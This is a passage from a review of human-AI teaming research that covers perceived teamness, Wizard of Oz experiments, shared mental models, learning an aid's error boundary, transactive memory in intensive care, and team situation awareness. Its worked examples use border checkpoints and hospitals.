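Cohen and colleagues suggest that the teamness of an interaction shapes how a person sees the aid and how far they trust it, and that these perceptions then shape the next interaction. For example, an officer who thinks of the face matcher as a crude tool may never ask it to compare a second photograph. The officer then never sees it correct itself, and goes on thinking of it as crude.

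The loop may not always reinforce itself. An officer who comes to trust the system completely has no reason to question it, so high trust could reduce teamness as easily as raise it. Cohen and colleagues do not specify when to expect each effect, so their hypothesis about how the parts of the loop are connected cannot yet predict what a particular officer will do.

Researchers have tested some of the links separately. They have varied what an agent does and measured whether people feel part of a team, and they have varied what people believe about a partner and observed how the work changes. The link from teamness to later trust is harder to test because an experimenter cannot assign a pair to have high teamness. The experimenter would have to change the interface or task, confirm that the interaction changed as intended, and then measure trust over several more rounds.

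### What makes an aid seem like a teammate

The most detailed account of teammate-likeness comes from Wynne and Lyons (2018), in *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness*. They divide it into six perceptions. People see a machine as more of a teammate when it seems:

- able to act on its own initiative
- well-intentioned towards them
- dependent on them for its work, as they are on it
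- interested in a relationship beyond the task
- able to communicate richly
- in step with their own understanding of the situation.

People can perceive intentions or interests in a machine that has none. A face matcher that displays one word probably seems to have very few of these qualities, however accurate it is.

Wynne and Lyons later began to turn the model into a questionnaire. They wrote 65 statements and tested them on 232 people recruited online, who each rated the most advanced technology they used at work or at home. They dropped 16 statements that fitted poorly, leaving 49. Average ratings were near the middle of the five-point scale, which Wynne and Lyons interpret as a moderate degree of teammate-likeness. This may overstate the result, because people also choose the middle of a scale when a question makes little sense to them, and it is hard to judge how benevolent a technology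 is. The six sets of ratings were also fairly strongly correlated, so they may partly reflect how much people like the technology in general. Wynne and Lyons left validation of the scale to a further study.

Theorists have emphasised initiative more than any other quality, and experimenters can vary it. In *Is it me or is it us*, a preregistered experiment by Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), 94 participants each worked with an agent at three levels of autonomy (none, partial and high). The researchers measured four signs of feeling part of a team: how interdependent the task seemed, how distinct the roles seemed, how much the agent seemed like a team member rather than a tool, and how much participants identified with the team. All four were higher with partial autonomy than with none, but high autonomy raised them no further.

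The results from Müller and colleagues fit a curve that rises and then stays level better than the inverted U they describe. They found no difference between partial and high autonomy, so their results don't show that the perception falls again. Participants' comments suggest that it stopped rising because, once the agent could do something by itself, people cared more about human-like cues and whether it communicated and collaborated with them.

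Interdependence may be another reason. A person and an agent depend on each other less when the agent has no autonomy and contributes little, or when it can do the whole job with little help from the person. If an airport gate opened automatically whenever the faces matched, the system would be more autonomous, and the officer would have less reason to feel part of a team with it.

This experiment tests whether an agent's behaviour affects perceived teamness. Every participant met all three agents, so differences between people cannot explain the result. However, people who can compare agents side by side may notice differences that would not matter to someone who uses a single system every day. The experiment also does not show whether participants who felt more like a team worked more like one. Feeling like a team and working like one are judged by different criteria. For example, Müller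 and colleagues count role differences as a sign that people perceive a team, whereas Cohen and colleagues' criterion for teamness does not require them.

### Believing that a partner is an AI

Researchers often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the AI, to study how believing that a partner is an AI affects people. The experiment with a supposedly synthetic drone pilot worked this way. The method lets researchers study systems that don't exist yet. It can also separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the AI's limitations, if the hidden person behaves just as an openly human partner would.

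Musick, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, used an unusual version of it. Teams of three played a game in which they had to escape from an island by collecting six objects in as few moves as possible. Each player could cross a kind of terrain that the others could not. Players could not talk, but they could hint at their intentions by moving in an obvious direction or skipping a turn. There were 46 teams, all of them entirely human:

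- In 15 teams, the players knew that everyone was human.
- In another 15, two participants knew about each other but believed that the third player was an AI. An experimenter played this part, imitating how typical players behaved.
- In the remaining 16, participants believed that both of their teammates were AIs.

After the game, the researchers interviewed the players for an average of just under seven minutes. Players who knew their teammates were human described learning to anticipate one another and signalling what they meant to do. Players who believed they had two AI teammates mostly reacted to what the others had just done. They complained that they could not communicate, but rarely tried the available signals.

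Players with one human teammate and one supposed AI teammate were much more like players in all-human teams, and most also signalled to the AI. In 11 of the 15 teams, at least one player described treating the AI the same as the human teammate, though two of those 11 teams also included a player who had more or less ignored it. Musick and colleagues suggest that the presence of a second human put people in the frame of mind for teamwork, and that they then noticed the AI behaving like a teammate too.

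They describe their own feedback loop, in which a shared understanding of the game helps players anticipate one another, anticipation leads them to adjust and signal, and the signals improve the shared understanding. Participants playing with two supposed AIs did not enter the loop because they assumed it was impossible.

Musick and colleagues argue that the differences must come from perception, because all the "AIs" behaved like people. This is not quite right for the players with two supposed AIs, because their teammates were other participants who had been told the same story and so also made little effort to signal or coordinate. One player's complaint that the AI was not adapting may have been accurate. The belief that their teammates were AIs probably still started the problem, but the teammates' behaviour could then have kept it going. That would be a small example of the loop that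 Cohen and colleagues propose, in which low expectations produce the behaviour that confirms them.

The evidence is also limited to what people said. Musick and colleagues did not compare the teams' performance, and a player's impression of shared understanding may be wrong. A three-player game without speech is very different from a nurse reading a sepsis alert. The nurse's situation is closer to the game's least promising arrangement, in which one person had only machines for partners, although a hospital could perhaps improve this by having two nurses discuss alerts together.

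Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance*, measured performance. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled its thrust and the other two controlled its direction, and each had only a partial view. Ten teams had three participants. In another 12 teams, two participants flew with "Alice", who was supposedly an advanced AI but was really an experimenter expert at the task. The corresponding teammate in the all-human teams was new to it.

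The teams with Alice passed fewer rings, although they should have had an advantage. The difference was significant for the smaller rings but not for the large ones. Participants flying with Alice moved their controls more often, talked less and had wider pupils, which usually indicates greater arousal. Qin and colleagues think these participants were trying to compensate for shortcomings they perceived in the AI. Over the three sessions, participants came to rate Alice as more helpful and trustworthy, but their teams still did worse.

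Qin and colleagues suggest that reduced communication contributed to the poor performance. But the gap was just as clear in the trials where nobody could communicate, so reduced communication is unlikely to be the main cause. The two kinds of team also differed in more than whether they believed a teammate was an AI. An expert controlling the thrust may fly differently from a beginner, perhaps faster, and leave the others less time to steer. The two kinds of team also took part in separate phases of the study. No teams flew with the same expert introduced as a person, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from believing that Alice was an AI.

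Qin and colleagues also attribute some of the gap to the AI's limited ability to adapt to human cues, but this explanation is odd because the "AI" was actually a person. In the drone experiment, by contrast, a similar deception barely changed the crews' scores. It seems that beliefs about a partner can change how people behave, but the effect on performance is uncertain and probably depends on the task.

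Preparing for a task together may matter more than people's beliefs about each other. *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* describes two studies of people working with human or autonomous partners. In the first, changing the team's structure made no significant difference to performance. In the second, participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner beforehand, and this improved their feelings about the work, their behaviour and their performance. A shared plan could raise teamness, but people with a plan also know what they are supposed to do, which would help even someone working alone.

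### The limits of the wizard

Even a perfectly controlled Wizard of Oz experiment examines how participants work with a person they believe is an AI. That person, the wizard, understands the task, notices confusion and recovers from mistakes as a human does, but real systems fail differently. For example, a face matcher may be excellent with most photographs and poor with one particular kind, and an officer learns to work with it by discovering that pattern. A wizard can reproduce the pattern only if the experimenters already know it.

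Cohen and colleagues use the term "assumption gap" for a related problem, in which researchers design experiments around abilities that AI does not have. Their example from face matching is a heat map that highlights the features behind a "mismatch". The heat maps available in 2023 made no demonstrable difference to team-like performance in checkpoint simulations, even though they sound like an ideal way to explain the system's decisions. If a human "wizard" simulating the system supplied excellent explanations, officers might cooperate with it well, but researchers would learn little about the equipment that an airport could buy.

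The deception can fail, as it may have in the drone experiment, but only four participants in Musick and colleagues' study failed a check of whether they believed the story. Banning conversation helped because it removed the easiest way to recognise a person, though it also took away much of what makes people feel part of a team.

Researchers no longer need a person to simulate an AI's side of a conversation. Rahdari and colleagues gave their clinicians real language models, which produced the long answers that the clinicians skimmed. Using real models also has drawbacks. Commercial developers reveal little about how their models acquired their abilities, and Cohen and colleagues warned in 2023 that open-source alternatives could perform considerably worse. Neither method reproduces the risk of a real decision. Wrongly accepting a "match" in a laboratory doesn't admit anyone to the country,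 and people's willingness to depend on an aid may differ considerably when a mistake has consequences.

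## Shared mental models and knowing who knows what

An officer who has learned which photographs a face matcher handles badly has a mental model of the matcher and can use it to predict what the matcher will do. A mental model can work well without being correct. In their review, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022) repeat an old example of people who clear a calculator many more times than they need to. The habit does no harm, so people have no reason to change it.

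Cooke and her colleagues argue that researchers learn more about a team from how its members interact than from what they know. With decision aids, though, it matters in practice whether the person knows when the aid is likely to be wrong.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas introduced shared mental models as a way to study team training. In 1993 they proposed that each team member has as many as four mental models. The checkpoint examples here are invented.

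| Model | What it covers | At the checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | The camera needs even lighting |
| Task | The procedures, the possible outcomes and how to handle them | A traveller whose face does not match goes to a second interview |
| Team interaction | Roles, and who tells whom what | The officer decides, but calls a supervisor when in doubt |
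| Team members | Teammates' tendencies, beliefs and personalities | The supervisor is reluctant to detain families |

It is not obvious whether an officer's knowledge of the face matcher belongs under equipment or team members. The matcher's poor performance on old photographs is a fact about equipment, but someone who regards the system as a teammate would list that fact under team members. The officer can use it the same way in either case, but the choice matters because teammates, unlike a camera, are also expected to have models of the officer.

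### Similarity and accuracy

Researchers usually measure a shared mental model by asking each team member the same questions. Similarity is the share of questions two members answer identically, and accuracy is the share they answer correctly.

Suppose two officers each answer ten yes-or-no questions about when the face matcher is reliable. If they give the same ten answers and four are wrong, their similarity is 100% and their accuracy is 60%. Another two officers each get eight right but miss different questions. Their accuracy is 80%, but their similarity is only 60% because they disagree on four questions. At least one of them is right on every question, but this helps only if each knows when to ask the other.

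Similarity and accuracy both seem to matter in human teams. Andrews and colleagues describe a field study of 71 military combat teams, which performed better when their members had more similar models of the task and of the team. Teams with more accurate models of the task also performed better, though some other studies found only a marginal effect. Similarity is enough by itself where any convention will do, such as passing on the right in a corridor. But face matching has a correct answer, so officers who all believe the system is infallible will let impostors through even though their models agree.

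### What knowing about old photographs is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of every 1,000 travellers have old photographs. The face matcher is right for 99% of recent photographs but only 80% of old ones, while an officer working alone is right for 90% of either kind. Wrongly passing an impostor and wrongly stopping an honest traveller count as equal errors here.

| What the officer does | Errors per 1,000 travellers |
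| --- | --- |
| Judges every face without the system | 100 |
| Follows the system every time | 48 |
| Follows the system for recent photographs and judges the old ones personally | 28 |
| Follows the system except when the traveller wears glasses | About 58 |

The officer who knows that the system is weakest on old photographs overrides it in those cases, and together they do better than either could alone. An officer who knew only that the system's average accuracy was about 95%, compared with their own 90%, would follow it every time and do no better than the system alone.

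The last officer wrongly believes that glasses confuse the system. If a fifth of travellers wear glasses, and glasses make no difference to the system or the officer, this belief adds about ten errors, so a wrong model of the aid can be worse than having no model.

The benefit also depends on the officer's own skill. If the officer were right about only 75% of old photographs, overriding the system on those photographs would produce 58 errors instead of 28. And the officer has to judge them independently, which is hard with "match" already on the screen.

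### Learning where an aid fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an aid gets right and those it gets wrong. If h(x) is the aid's output for case x, the error boundary is a function f(x, h(x)) that is true when the output is correct and false when it isn't. The person's mental model, m(x′), is a guess at this function based on the features x′ that the person can see, which may differ from those the aid uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed tablets, while the software has only the health record.

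To study how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for pressing the button. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when

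4p − 16(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 0.8. The workers could not learn to recognise defects themselves, because the researchers generated the rule for defects at random. They could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

On average, workers did learn. In one worker's case, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The worker first learned to override Marvin for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour was irrelevant. Most of this worker's mistakes came before about the 45th round.

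Workers did better when they could describe Marvin's failures with one rule ("red and square") than when they needed two ("red and square, or small and circular"). They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. They also improved more slowly when Marvin's failures were partly random, occurring only inside the boundary but not every time. When Marvin was wrong in 85% of cases inside the boundary and 15% of cases outside it, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half.

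Some of those workers may have been cautious rather than confused. With a 15% error rate outside the boundary, accepting a recommendation there earned an average of only 1 cent (4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15). The experiments had 25 workers per condition, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried but couldn't learn. More importantly, the game had a compute button, which an airport doesn't, so it tested whether workers knew when to override the AI but not whether they could then find the right answer themselves.

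Marvin's users also found out after each round whether they had chosen well, whereas an officer who passes an impostor will probably never hear about it. The officer could therefore work with a face matcher for years without learning its error boundary.

Updates can make a learned boundary obsolete. In earlier work, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of an AI can make people and the AI perform worse together if it introduces errors where people have learned to trust it. Suppose the supplier updates the face matcher so that it is right for 96% of both old and recent photographs. Its own errors fall from 48 to 40 per 1,000. But an officer who keeps overriding it for old photographs will now make 52 errors, up from 28. Even an officer who learns about the change and follows the new system every time will make 40, which is still more than the 28 before the update.

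### Telling people instead

An employer could tell officers where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people were shown how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could improve the decisions people made with the AI. How much they helped, if at all, depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and whether people could correct them, as in the example of the officer who is poor at judging old photographs.

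The descriptions had no significant effect on how trustworthy or helpful people thought the AI was. People can therefore use an aid better without rating it as more trustworthy or helpful, and a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement.

People can understand how an aid works without knowing where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with a writing assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Participants given a structural explanation of the system understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. This was one small experiment on a low-stakes task, but it is a reason for an airport to train staff with old photographs before teaching them about neural networks.

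### What an aid can share

When two people share a mental model, each has some understanding of the other, and their expectations agree. With a person and an AI aid, one of these can be present without the other.

A person nearly always has some model of the aid, good or bad, but the aid usually has no model of the person. An ordinary face matcher compares two images the same way whether the officer is an expert or a trainee, and a sepsis alert makes predictions about the patient, not the nurse. A conversational aid has more information about the person, because it can use what a doctor has typed and any notes that the hospital stores for the aid. But Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) report in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that, even in recent work, people often learn about the AI while the AI maintains no model of them.

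An AI aid can be built to model its user. In a Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) developed a way to infer people's decision strategies from their behaviour, such as whether they analysed the information or took a shortcut. Walsh then compared five groups of people who worked through 12 map-based tasks with an AI. Performance improved when the person and the AI each had a model of the other, but the effects were mixed when only one did. Users also consulted fewer sources of information when the AI had a model of them. That saves effort, but it would be worrying at a checkpoint if the sources were the two faces.

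Agreement is the easiest part of a shared mental model to test, but only on questions that both sides can answer. An officer and a face-matching system can both assess whether two faces match, but only the officer can say when an override is likely. Some researchers have also described a shared mental model as something inside a robot. Andrews and colleagues object that sharing is a relation, which nobody can establish without examining the person's model as well. They concluded in 2022 that nobody had yet quantitatively linked any version of the idea to better performance by people and AI together. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) nevertheless attribute the frequent underperformance of human-AI teams to poor team cognition and inadequate mutual understanding. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to confirm when so few studies measure understanding on both sides.

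### Agreeing with a computer about Mars

*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) describes a randomised experiment at Georgia Tech that shows how hard it is to interpret agreement. Ninety people, recruited online, decided whether a probe should attempt to land on Mars. A "mission computer" proposed a trajectory. Participants studied six charts of it, made an initial decision, saw whether the computer agreed, and then made a final decision. Each did six practice rounds and ten real ones.

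The researchers varied participants' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what may come next. Some participants got no information about conditions around Mars, others saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle, and the rest saw the same information and had to answer questions about it. Separately, half of the participants had to mark each trajectory chart as good, bad or uncertain, which made six groups.

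Participants who knew nothing about the conditions initially agreed with the computer about 60–85% of the time, compared with 80–95% for those who knew about them (p = 0.0001). But after participants had seen the computer's answer, agreement averaged about 90% however much they knew about the conditions. Marking the charts did not significantly affect the initial or final decision, and it tended to make the task more frustrating.

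Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people without the information relied too much on the computer. The evidence for this is weak because the computer was always right. Participants who switched to its answer were correct to do so, and the uninformed participants ended up about as accurate as the rest. Informed participants might well have caught more errors if the computer had made any, but the experiment could not test this.

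Initial agreement also does not show that participants understood the computer. A person and a computer can agree simply because both do the task well. The participants with more information had a better model of the task, which is valuable, but nobody asked them to predict when the computer would be wrong.

### Building common ground in conversation

People can try to establish agreement with a conversational aid during the conversation. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties to a conversation share and know they share. People build it by presenting something, asking for clarification, repairing misunderstandings and accepting the result. Human pairs who repeatedly describe the same objects to each other gradually use fewer words, for example by shortening "the one with the black spiral on pink" to "the spiral".

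Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether this happens with an AI. After a practice round, forty people each solved four puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to recreate it from a set of 24. Half of the participants were helpers and half were workers, with GPT-4.1 in the other role. In half of each group, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress. The same four pieces appeared in every puzzle, so the pairs could develop shorthand for them.

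Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the helper could see snapshots of the worker's progress. But they did not improve from one puzzle to the next, with or without the snapshots. GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" after its partner had shortened this to "the checkerboard". People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did, and some started using its piece numbers.

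In earlier studies, human pairs who lost their shared view talked more to make up for it. The pairs with GPT-4.1 did less to clarify and repair misunderstandings. In one exchange, the participant placed a piece and asked whether it was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the participant's progress and went on to the next piece. In another, a participant corrected GPT-4.1 by having it rotate a piece 90 degrees, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

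This study had no human pairs, so the comparison with them comes from other studies, and it had only ten people in each combination of role and view. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. Poelitz and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.2 to classify the messages, and they expect other models to behave differently. The test itself will probably remain useful because it checks whether a pair can act on what they have supposedly agreed. A fluent reply such as "Great, the spiral is now at the top left" is poor evidence of common ground if the piece is somewhere else.

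### Spotting mismatches

Software might be able to detect when two models diverge. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, look for four kinds of mismatch in what teammates say to each other:

- a contradiction, in which one person believes something and the other believes the opposite
- an omission, in which one person lacks a belief that the other has
- a false belief, which the facts contradict
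- an unsupported belief, which nothing confirms or contradicts.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz recorded 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One person had written descriptions of the targets, and the other had the binoculars needed to find and photograph them. A language model tracked what each person appeared to believe and found 1,447 mismatches, most of them omissions. The number per pair ranged from 44 to 176. A pair's average number of mismatches over the first three levels correlated moderately (0.56) with its number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that some pairs may just have consistently high or low counts, in which case the early mismatches would not cause or predict anything in particular.

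Although both members of every pair were human, the categories fit decision aids quite well. When Melissa Beebe received a sepsis alert that took no account of her patient's leukaemia, the mismatch was an omission by the software. Detecting it automatically would have required a record of what Beebe knew and what information the software had used. An alert that displays only its conclusion does not show what information the software used.

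Omissions are also not always a problem. A photographer does not need to remember every word of the written descriptions if the other person can supply them when needed. A detector that flagged every gap between a nurse's understanding and an alert would be unbearable, so it would have to flag only the gaps that matter to the decision.

### When the work changes

Even a good shared understanding goes out of date. Lindley and colleagues use the term "coordination continuity" for how well people and AI agents maintain a workable basis for acting together as their work changes. They describe a cycle in which collaborators build a shared understanding, act on it, and have to rebuild it after their understandings diverge.

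Their evidence comes from three teams, including their own. In a scientific team, an AI agent asked members structured questions before it wrote any analysis code. Three people gave three different answers to one question, though they had presumably thought they agreed. In the researchers' own team, agents consulted written goals first, but these often stayed the same when the team's thinking changed. The discussion that had changed people's minds was somewhere in 186 meeting transcripts. These cases illustrate the idea but do not test it, and all three involve long projects rather than single recommendations.

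Decision aids can have the same trouble, because someone writes down their criteria at a particular time for a particular purpose. The Patriot system's classification criteria, for example, did not fit the threat in Iraq in 2003. A hospital that changes the threshold of its sepsis alert, or starts treating a different mix of patients, could leave its nurses with an outdated mental model of the alert.

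### Transactive memory

Nobody on a large team can know everything, and a good team does not need everyone to. Transactive memory is a team's division of knowledge, together with its members' knowledge of who knows what. Researchers commonly look for three signs of it:

- Specialisation: members know different things. A pharmacist knows about drug interactions, and a nurse knows how the patient was an hour ago.
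- Credibility: members believe that what the others know is accurate. The nurse acts on the pharmacist's warning without looking it up.
- Coordination: members can combine their knowledge smoothly. The nurse asks the pharmacist before giving the drug, not afterwards.

A team can be too specialised, because people need to know enough about a colleague's subject to realise when to ask. Andrews and colleagues cite a finding by Cooke that teams in several fields became less specialised over time, and that learning more about one another's jobs was associated with better performance.

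Knowing who knows what is particularly difficult with a decision aid. A nurse can ask a pharmacist whether they have taken a patient's kidney failure into account, but many alerts have no way to take such a question, so the nurse has to know beforehand which information the software uses. The knowledge is also one-sided. The nurse may know what to consult the software for, but the software has no record that this nurse knows about the patient's dialysis and does not prompt the nurse for that information.

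### Consulting a machine in intensive care

The most direct study of transactive memory with AI took place in a Swiss teaching hospital. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four. Each team diagnosed and treated a simulated patient with a heart attack, multiple injuries or septic shock. The AI agent was a ventilator that continuously adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. All participants had used it for at least six months.

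Observers coded 9,850 events from video, such as getting information from the ventilator or a colleague, proposing a new hypothesis, and speaking up with information that contradicted others' words or actions. Bienefeld and colleagues then calculated how often one kind of event directly followed another, compared with chance. A z-value above 1.96 means the sequence occurred significantly more often than chance, and one below −1.96 means it occurred significantly less often. The researchers split the teams at the median of a clinical performance score.

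| Sequence of events | Better teams (z) | Worse teams (z) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information from the ventilator, then a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Information from the ventilator, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Information from a colleague, then a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Information from a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams did not consult the ventilator significantly more often than the worse ones, but they differed in what followed. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt when it comes from a machine, because they are less afraid of embarrassment or of offending a colleague. They also warn that staff may hide behind the technology and keep quiet about their own doubts.

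The result for speaking up is stronger than the one for new hypotheses. The article gives a p-value of 0.012 for the worse teams' z of 1.55, which is probably a misprint for 0.12. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. A rough test for a difference is to divide the gap between the two z-values by √2. This gives 1.0 for new hypotheses, which chance could easily produce, and 3.0 for speaking up, which chance probably would not produce.

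The negative values for colleagues may be less discouraging than they look. Conversation comes in runs, so one question to a colleague may often directly follow another. That alone would make every other event follow such a question less often than chance predicts, even if the conversation led to a good hypothesis a minute later.

The study was also observational. Consulting the ventilator may have helped teams think, or better clinicians may have been quicker to see what its readings implied. The ventilator carried out a task and displayed data but did not recommend a diagnosis, so the staff had to form their own hypotheses. A system that displayed "septic shock" might have had the opposite effect by giving them a hypothesis to accept.

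### Is prediction enough?

Jonker and colleagues, in a 2010 account described by Andrews and colleagues, say that two parties share a mental model to the extent that they give the same answers to questions about the task and the team, and so have compatible expectations. It doesn't matter what produces the answers. Defining a shared model by what it achieves is the usual reply to the objection that a face matcher has no mental model to share, because it remembers nothing about the officer and understands nothing about borders. Similarly, when Lindley and colleagues write that an agent "understands" something, they mean the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, not human-like comprehension.

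This is a sensible way to make the idea measurable, and it fits the case of the officer with the old photographs. The officer correctly predicts the system's failures and so makes fewer errors, regardless of what happens inside the system.

By this definition, sharing a mental model requires each party to predict the other. People can predict what a simple appliance will do without sharing a mental model with it. Most decision aids make no predictions about their users, so the officer and the face matcher share rather little, even though the officer has a good model of the face matcher.

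Prediction also works best in familiar cases. An officer may have noticed that old photographs cause trouble without knowing whether this is because faces change with age or because old prints are blurred. Both explanations predict the same failures with old photographs, but they predict different results for a traveller with a recent photograph and a face changed by illness. A mental model is supposed to explain as well as predict, and knowing the right explanation would help the officer in this unfamiliar case.

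The reply also leaves out commitment. Some theorists hold that team members must be committed to telling one another when something important changes. A colleague who starts having trouble with a certain kind of photograph can warn the officer, whereas the face matcher will display "match" just as before, even after a bad update. Its supplier could add a warning, but then the officer is depending on the supplier to keep that commitment.

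## Shared awareness of the situation

An officer may know that a face matcher does badly with old photographs and still not notice that the passport on the desk is nine years old. Knowing the matcher's weakness is part of the officer's mental model, which changes slowly. Noticing the passport's age takes situation awareness, which has to be updated as the situation changes.

The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later chaired the National Academies committee on human-AI teaming. In 1988 Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them soon. Suppose a child arrives at a trauma unit after a road accident. A doctor who notices a fast pulse and falling blood pressure has reached level 1. Level 2 is realising that the child is probably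 bleeding internally, and level 3 is expecting the child to go into shock within minutes without a blood transfusion. The doctor can go wrong at any level, for example by mistaking the fast pulse for a sign of fear, or by recognising the bleeding but thinking there is time for a scan.

People do not have to go through the levels in order. The belief that they do is a frequent misconception that Endsley has been keen to correct, according to *State-of-Science*, a review of the field by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues. For example, an experienced doctor who hears how an accident happened may suspect internal bleeding, and then look for falling blood pressure.

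Good awareness tends to go with good performance. The National Academies report cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance, though this count does not show how strong the relationship was. But a doctor using a decision aid can perform well with little awareness by following a correct recommendation without understanding it, much as a pilot can while the autopilot is flying.

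### Three accounts of a team's awareness

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what more than one of them needs to know.

Suppose the doctor leading the trauma team needs to know the child's blood pressure, whether the pulse is rising, how the pupils look and whether the abdomen is swelling. A nurse needs to know the blood pressure, whether the pulse is rising and how much blood is ready. The doctor is right about all four facts and scores 4/4. The nurse thinks the pulse is steady when it is rising, but is right about the other two facts and scores 2/3. Of the two facts that both need, they share only the blood pressure. If the nurse has to act on the pulse, the doctor's knowledge of it does not make up for the nurse's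 mistake. The nurse's ignorance of the pupils does not matter, because the nurse does not need that information.

On this account, an aid helps when it gets each fact to the person whose job requires it. Showing everything to everyone could bury the information each person needs. The National Academies committee recommends displays tailored to each role, with an option to see a colleague's view.

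A rival account, distributed situation awareness, treats awareness as a property of the whole system, including its instruments and records. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, base it on interactions between human and non-human agents. In this account, the doctor and nurse do not need the same picture of the child's condition. The monitor beside the bed has already registered the rising pulse, so the system has the information, but it must reach the nurse in time.

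Stanton and colleagues use the example of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, what control inputs to make, or that the aircraft had stalled. Paul Salmon, a human-factors researcher, argues that systems, not individuals, lose awareness, so investigators should ask why the system failed rather than who lost awareness. In his experience, the problem is most often in how people and technology exchange information.

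Applied to a decision aid, this account predicts failures at the handover. In Melissa Beebe's hospital, for instance, the nurse knew about the patient's leukaemia, but that knowledge did not affect the sepsis alert. The prediction is useful but rather easy to confirm after the event, because almost any accident involves information that was in one place and would have helped in another.

Interactive team cognition leads to an account of shared awareness based on what a team does when something changes. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner (2006) ask whether every member must be independently aware of a critical change, or whether awareness can emerge as members interact. They propose a measure, "coordinated awareness of situations by teams", of how members perceive and respond together to unexpected events, such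 as the roadblocks in the drone experiments.

Suppose a sensor comes loose and the child's monitor freezes on a normal blood pressure. The nurse remarks that the child looks pale, the doctor feels for a pulse, and a colleague finds the loose sensor. None of them understood the whole situation at the start, but the team detected the problem and dealt with it. On this account, an aid's accuracy in routine cases is a poor measure of the team's awareness. If the aid keeps displaying "low risk" because of the frozen reading, the team has to notice the change and also discount the aid's output.

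The accounts differ on when a large shared screen would help a hospital trauma team. In Endsley's account, it would help if people lacked facts that their jobs required. In the distributed account, it would help if it repaired a faulty exchange, such as when the examiner calls out findings and nobody hears them. In Gorman and colleagues' account, it would help only if the team responded better to surprises. The screen could also do harm under this account, since people may stop telling one another things that they assume everyone has read.

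These differences shrink when one officer works with one face matcher. Endsley's account then mainly concerns what the officer knows, and a screen with two buttons allows little coordination. The distributed account still applies to information that the equipment holds but never passes on, such as the poor quality of an image.

### How an aid raises or lowers awareness

An aid can improve perception by selecting cues. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, designed a display for teams that treat injured children. Team leaders usually hear information from the ambulance crew and then from whoever is examining the child, and doctors said it could be hard to keep track of it all. The display lists findings as they come in, highlights the abnormal ones and uses colour to show which vital signs have changed.

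Selecting what to show can also hide gaps in the team's information. The display showed whether each recorded finding was normal, but not which potentially critical findings the team had yet to collect. A doctor could be reassured by the absence of warnings even though nobody had examined the abdomen. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest also displaying which information is missing. Deciding what to highlight is a judgement, but people may check it less carefully because they don't recognise it as one. The doctors in the study worried less about this kind of summary than about recommendations, and one expected it to be "pretty objective".

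At the level of comprehension, an aid can save the doctor some work by marking a blood pressure as abnormal for a child of that age. It can also supply an interpretation that the doctor may not know how to use. One doctor who was shown a mock-up with a risk level wondered whether "medium risk" meant that the system recommended the treatment or not.

The National Academies report distinguishes uncertainty about the data, about how the system classifies them, about its projections, and about whether a course of action will work. Each kind needs a different response. A doctor who doubts a reading can repeat it, while one who doubts the classification should consider another diagnosis. A single confidence figure does not show which response is needed.

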